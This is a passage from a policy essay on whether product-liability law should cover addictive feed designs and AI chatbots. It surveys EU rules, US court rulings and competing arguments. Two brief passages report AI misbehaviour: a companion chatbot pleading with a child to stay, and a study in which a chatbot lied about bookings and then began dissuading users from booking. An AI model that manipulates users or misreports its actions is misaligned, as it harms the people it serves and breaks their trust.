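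Psychological harm counts only if it is medically recognised and certified, affects the person's general health and could require treatment. Courts may take the World Health Organization's disease classification into account. Depression should qualify, but wasted time alone would not. It is less clear whether compulsive scrolling qualifies, because the classification doesn't list it as a separate disorder.

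Several rules would help a teenager who sued:

- A product must be as safe as the public is entitled to expect, taking into account how children foreseeably behave.
- A warning can't make a defective product safe, so a label like California's would not be a complete defence.
- If a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product is defective.
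- If scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can try to rebut this.
- The company's liability doesn't shrink because someone else, such as the maker of a video, also contributed to the damage.

A court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm that occurred. If the EU adopts the KIDS Act, its rule against endless feeds without meaningful breaks might qualify, which would make lawsuits over infinite scroll much easier.

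The old law still applies to products that were already on the market, unless the company substantially modifies them. Chatbot companies release new models every few months, so the new rules may apply to chatbots sooner than to long-established feeds.

The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return in October 2026, while the centre-right said the AI Act was enough, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes. The comparison fits a chatbot that gives a child dangerous instructions better than it fits a feed that keeps a child up until 2 a.m., because the feed may be working as its engineers intended rather than malfunctioning.

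### Why make companies responsible?

The main argument for treating these harms as product-safety problems is that companies are best placed to prevent them. STRIPED's *Judicial Primer on Algorithmic Harms* (2026), a Harvard guide for judges, describes engagement-based feeds as product designs built to maximise usage time and advertising revenue, rather than as neutral hosts of users' speech. Only the company can change that design, and its own tests may reveal a hazard years before outside researchers find it.

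One change by the company can also save parents a lot of work. If ten million families each spend half an hour finding and setting the right controls, that adds up to five million hours, and many other families never try.

*To Fix Social Media, Make Companies Pay the Price of Compulsive Use* (2026) proposes letting people sue over addictive design, but only where a reasonable alternative design existed. A company would not have to adopt a safer design if the loss in usefulness outweighed the gain in safety, so the rule shouldn't amount to a ban on social media.

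US courts disagree about whether product liability law applies to feeds. In 2023, a California state court held that social media platforms are not "products" but allowed negligence claims, which concern a company's conduct. A month later, a federal court compared some of the platforms' functions to tangible property and allowed product liability claims about those functions (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026). SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that California should treat platform features as products too.

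### Would anyone get addicted to drying paint?

Mike Masnick, who edits Techdirt, argues that content does the harm and that infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications are not inherently dangerous. In *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta*, published the day after the Los Angeles verdict, he asks readers to imagine an Instagram on which every video shows paint drying. He argues that nobody would become addicted to it, even if it kept all three features.

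He is right that the features need appealing content to work, but a harm can require both. A medicine bottle full of sugar would poison no one, yet it is still sensible to require child-resistant caps on bottles of medicine. If the same videos keep a teenager up until 2 a.m. with autoplay and until midnight without it, autoplay accounts for the extra two hours.

Researchers can test the effect of delivery by keeping the content the same and changing how it reaches people. When some Netflix users turned off autoplay, they watched less, even though the catalogue was the same. In the Indian notification experiment, people felt less stressed when their notifications arrived in batches. Both studies were fairly small and neither was about teenagers, but they show that delivery can matter even when the content doesn't change.

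Masnick's argument is much more persuasive about recommendation algorithms than about autoplay or notifications, because changing a personalised ranking changes which videos people see.

### Are design choices editorial choices?

Santa Clara law professor Eric Goldman calls the line between design and publication "illusory". He argues that because social media consists of other people's posts, deciding how to present them is part of publishing. Newspaper editors also choose what goes on the front page partly to sell more copies.

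Lawyers for the plaintiffs in the federal cases tried to separate the purpose of an algorithm from its content. They said they were challenging "attention farming", in which a platform aims to increase use whatever the posts are about. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2023) rejected this argument. It reasoned that a company which chooses posts to make money is still choosing posts, and that accepting the argument would remove legal protection from any website that earns revenue by keeping readers interested.

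However, the same court didn't accept that every feature is editorial. A company can let users limit their own time, or make an account easier to delete, without changing what it publishes. The court also distinguished notifications about other people's posts from those the company creates itself, such as Snapchat's awards. Its approach therefore separates some features from publishing, but still treats the ranking system as part of it.

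The Sling's *The First Amendment Does Not Grant Carte Blanche to Social Media* argues that platforms should be held responsible for their design, as other parties are for their editorial decisions. A newspaper, for example, can lose a libel case. But the comparison is limited, because libel law punishes false statements, not an editor's success in holding readers' attention.

Goldman's objection is mainly about what American law allows. It doesn't show that a feature is safe, and it carries less weight in the EU, where Section 230 and the First Amendment don't apply.

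### Does harm vary too much between users?

Masnick writes that investigators can trace a car crash to faulty brakes, but that social media affects each person differently and benefits some teenagers, including gay and transgender teenagers in hostile communities. In a follow-up, Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise*, he adds that experts reject the science behind the verdicts.

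Because effects vary between people, it is hard to prove what happened to any one person. This is a problem for lawsuits, but less of one for safety standards. Regulators can ban small parts from toys for toddlers even though most children never swallow one. A design-defect claim also doesn't depend on whether social media addiction exists, because the injury could be depression.

The benefits matter more, since applying the test means weighing them. A pause after 20 videos would do very little harm to an isolated gay teenager, while removing recommendations altogether might stop him finding people who support him. This is a good reason to judge features separately. It is also a reason to worry about leaving the decision to jurors, who hear from the injured person but rarely from people who would lose out if a feature were changed. Masnick notes that New Mexico used Meta's decision to encrypt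 private messages as evidence against the company, although encryption protects many people.

He also warns that companies will stop studying risks if their research ends up in front of a jury, and that small platforms can't afford six-week trials. A duty to test would address the first problem, because a company couldn't avoid the duty by staying ignorant. The EU directive also helps, because it judges a defence of scientific ignorance by the most advanced knowledge available, not by what the company knew. Small platforms would still need protection, perhaps a rule that shields them from lawsuits if they follow a published standard.

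### Is the argument stronger for chatbots?

Masnick's paint argument is weak when applied to a chatbot, because the same company supplies both the content and the delivery. If a companion chatbot tells a child that it will be lonely without her, nobody needs to separate the feature from another user's post. The logs also record exactly what the chatbot wrote, and the company can test a revised model on thousands of simulated conversations before releasing it.

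American law is moving towards treating these harms as product-safety problems but hasn't settled the question. In the Garcia case, the judge let a design-defect claim against Character.AI go ahead. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes this as an extension of the reasoning in the social media cases. The law firm McGuireWoods considers it still open whether a chatbot's output is a product or a service. A Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would class AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court, according to JD Supra's *Emerging Legal Challenges*. Hanson's *Citizens Group Says 25 States Are Eyeing AI Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a citizens' group counted 25 states that were considering laws to expose chatbot companies to liability and three that had passed protections.

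Free speech remains an obstacle. An analysis in Lawfare cites a case where a court refused to apply product liability to the publisher of a wild mushroom guide after readers relied on it and fell ill. A chatbot that gives bad advice about mushrooms looks quite similar to that guide, but one that pleads with a child to stay looks less so, because a book can't react when its reader closes it.

Two practical problems also weaken the case. There is much less evidence of harm from chatbots than from feeds, so it is harder to know which chatbot behaviours are dangerous. Fixing one harmful behaviour can also create another. When Williams and colleagues filtered out conversations in which a chatbot lied about bookings, it began to talk users out of booking instead. A company would therefore have to retest the whole model after each repair.

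### What could the alternatives change?

Product safety is one of several ways to deal with these harms. Another is a duty of loyalty, which would forbid companies from putting their own interests ahead of their users', much as the law forbids trustees from profiting at their beneficiaries' expense.

| Approach | What someone has to prove | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Product safety | A design's risks outweigh its benefits and, for damages, that it injured the claimant | The design, for every user |
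| Public health | A harm is common or serious enough to justify action | Sleep advice, school policies and mental health care |
| Consumer protection | A company misled or manipulated its users | Marketing claims, deceptive designs and some default settings |
| Age limits | A user is too young | Who can hold an account |
| Duty of loyalty | A company put its interests ahead of its users' | The goals it sets for ranking, and how it uses personal data |

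Public health measures require the least proof that any particular app causes harm, and they can help children whose distress is unrelated to phones. Masnick favours one such measure, more funding for young people's mental health care. But these measures do not change the feed, so taxpayers would keep paying for harm that a company could perhaps prevent more cheaply.

Consumer protection law works best when a company has said something untrue, as the New Mexico jury found that Meta had. A company that openly described its feed as hard to stop using would be harder to hold liable, unless the law also covered manipulative design, as the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would. Age limits avoid arguments about causation in individual cases, but they don't make the app safer for a 16-year-old, or for a 14-year-old who gets past the age check.

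A duty of loyalty would deal most directly with personalised ranking, where product-safety law is weakest. It would not require separating the algorithm from the videos. A court could ask whether the company had given viewing time more weight even though its own surveys showed that this made users less satisfied. But users' interests are hard to determine, especially those of a 13-year-old whose own views may not be settled. In the US, the duty would also face the same First Amendment challenge as other limits on ranking.

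Regulators can combine these approaches. They need little more evidence than they already have to ban companion chatbots that plead with users to stay. A pause in infinite scroll is easy enough to test on a random half of teenage users before making it compulsory. Feed ranking probably needs a different rule, because no one has yet described a safer version precisely enough for a court to compare it with the original.
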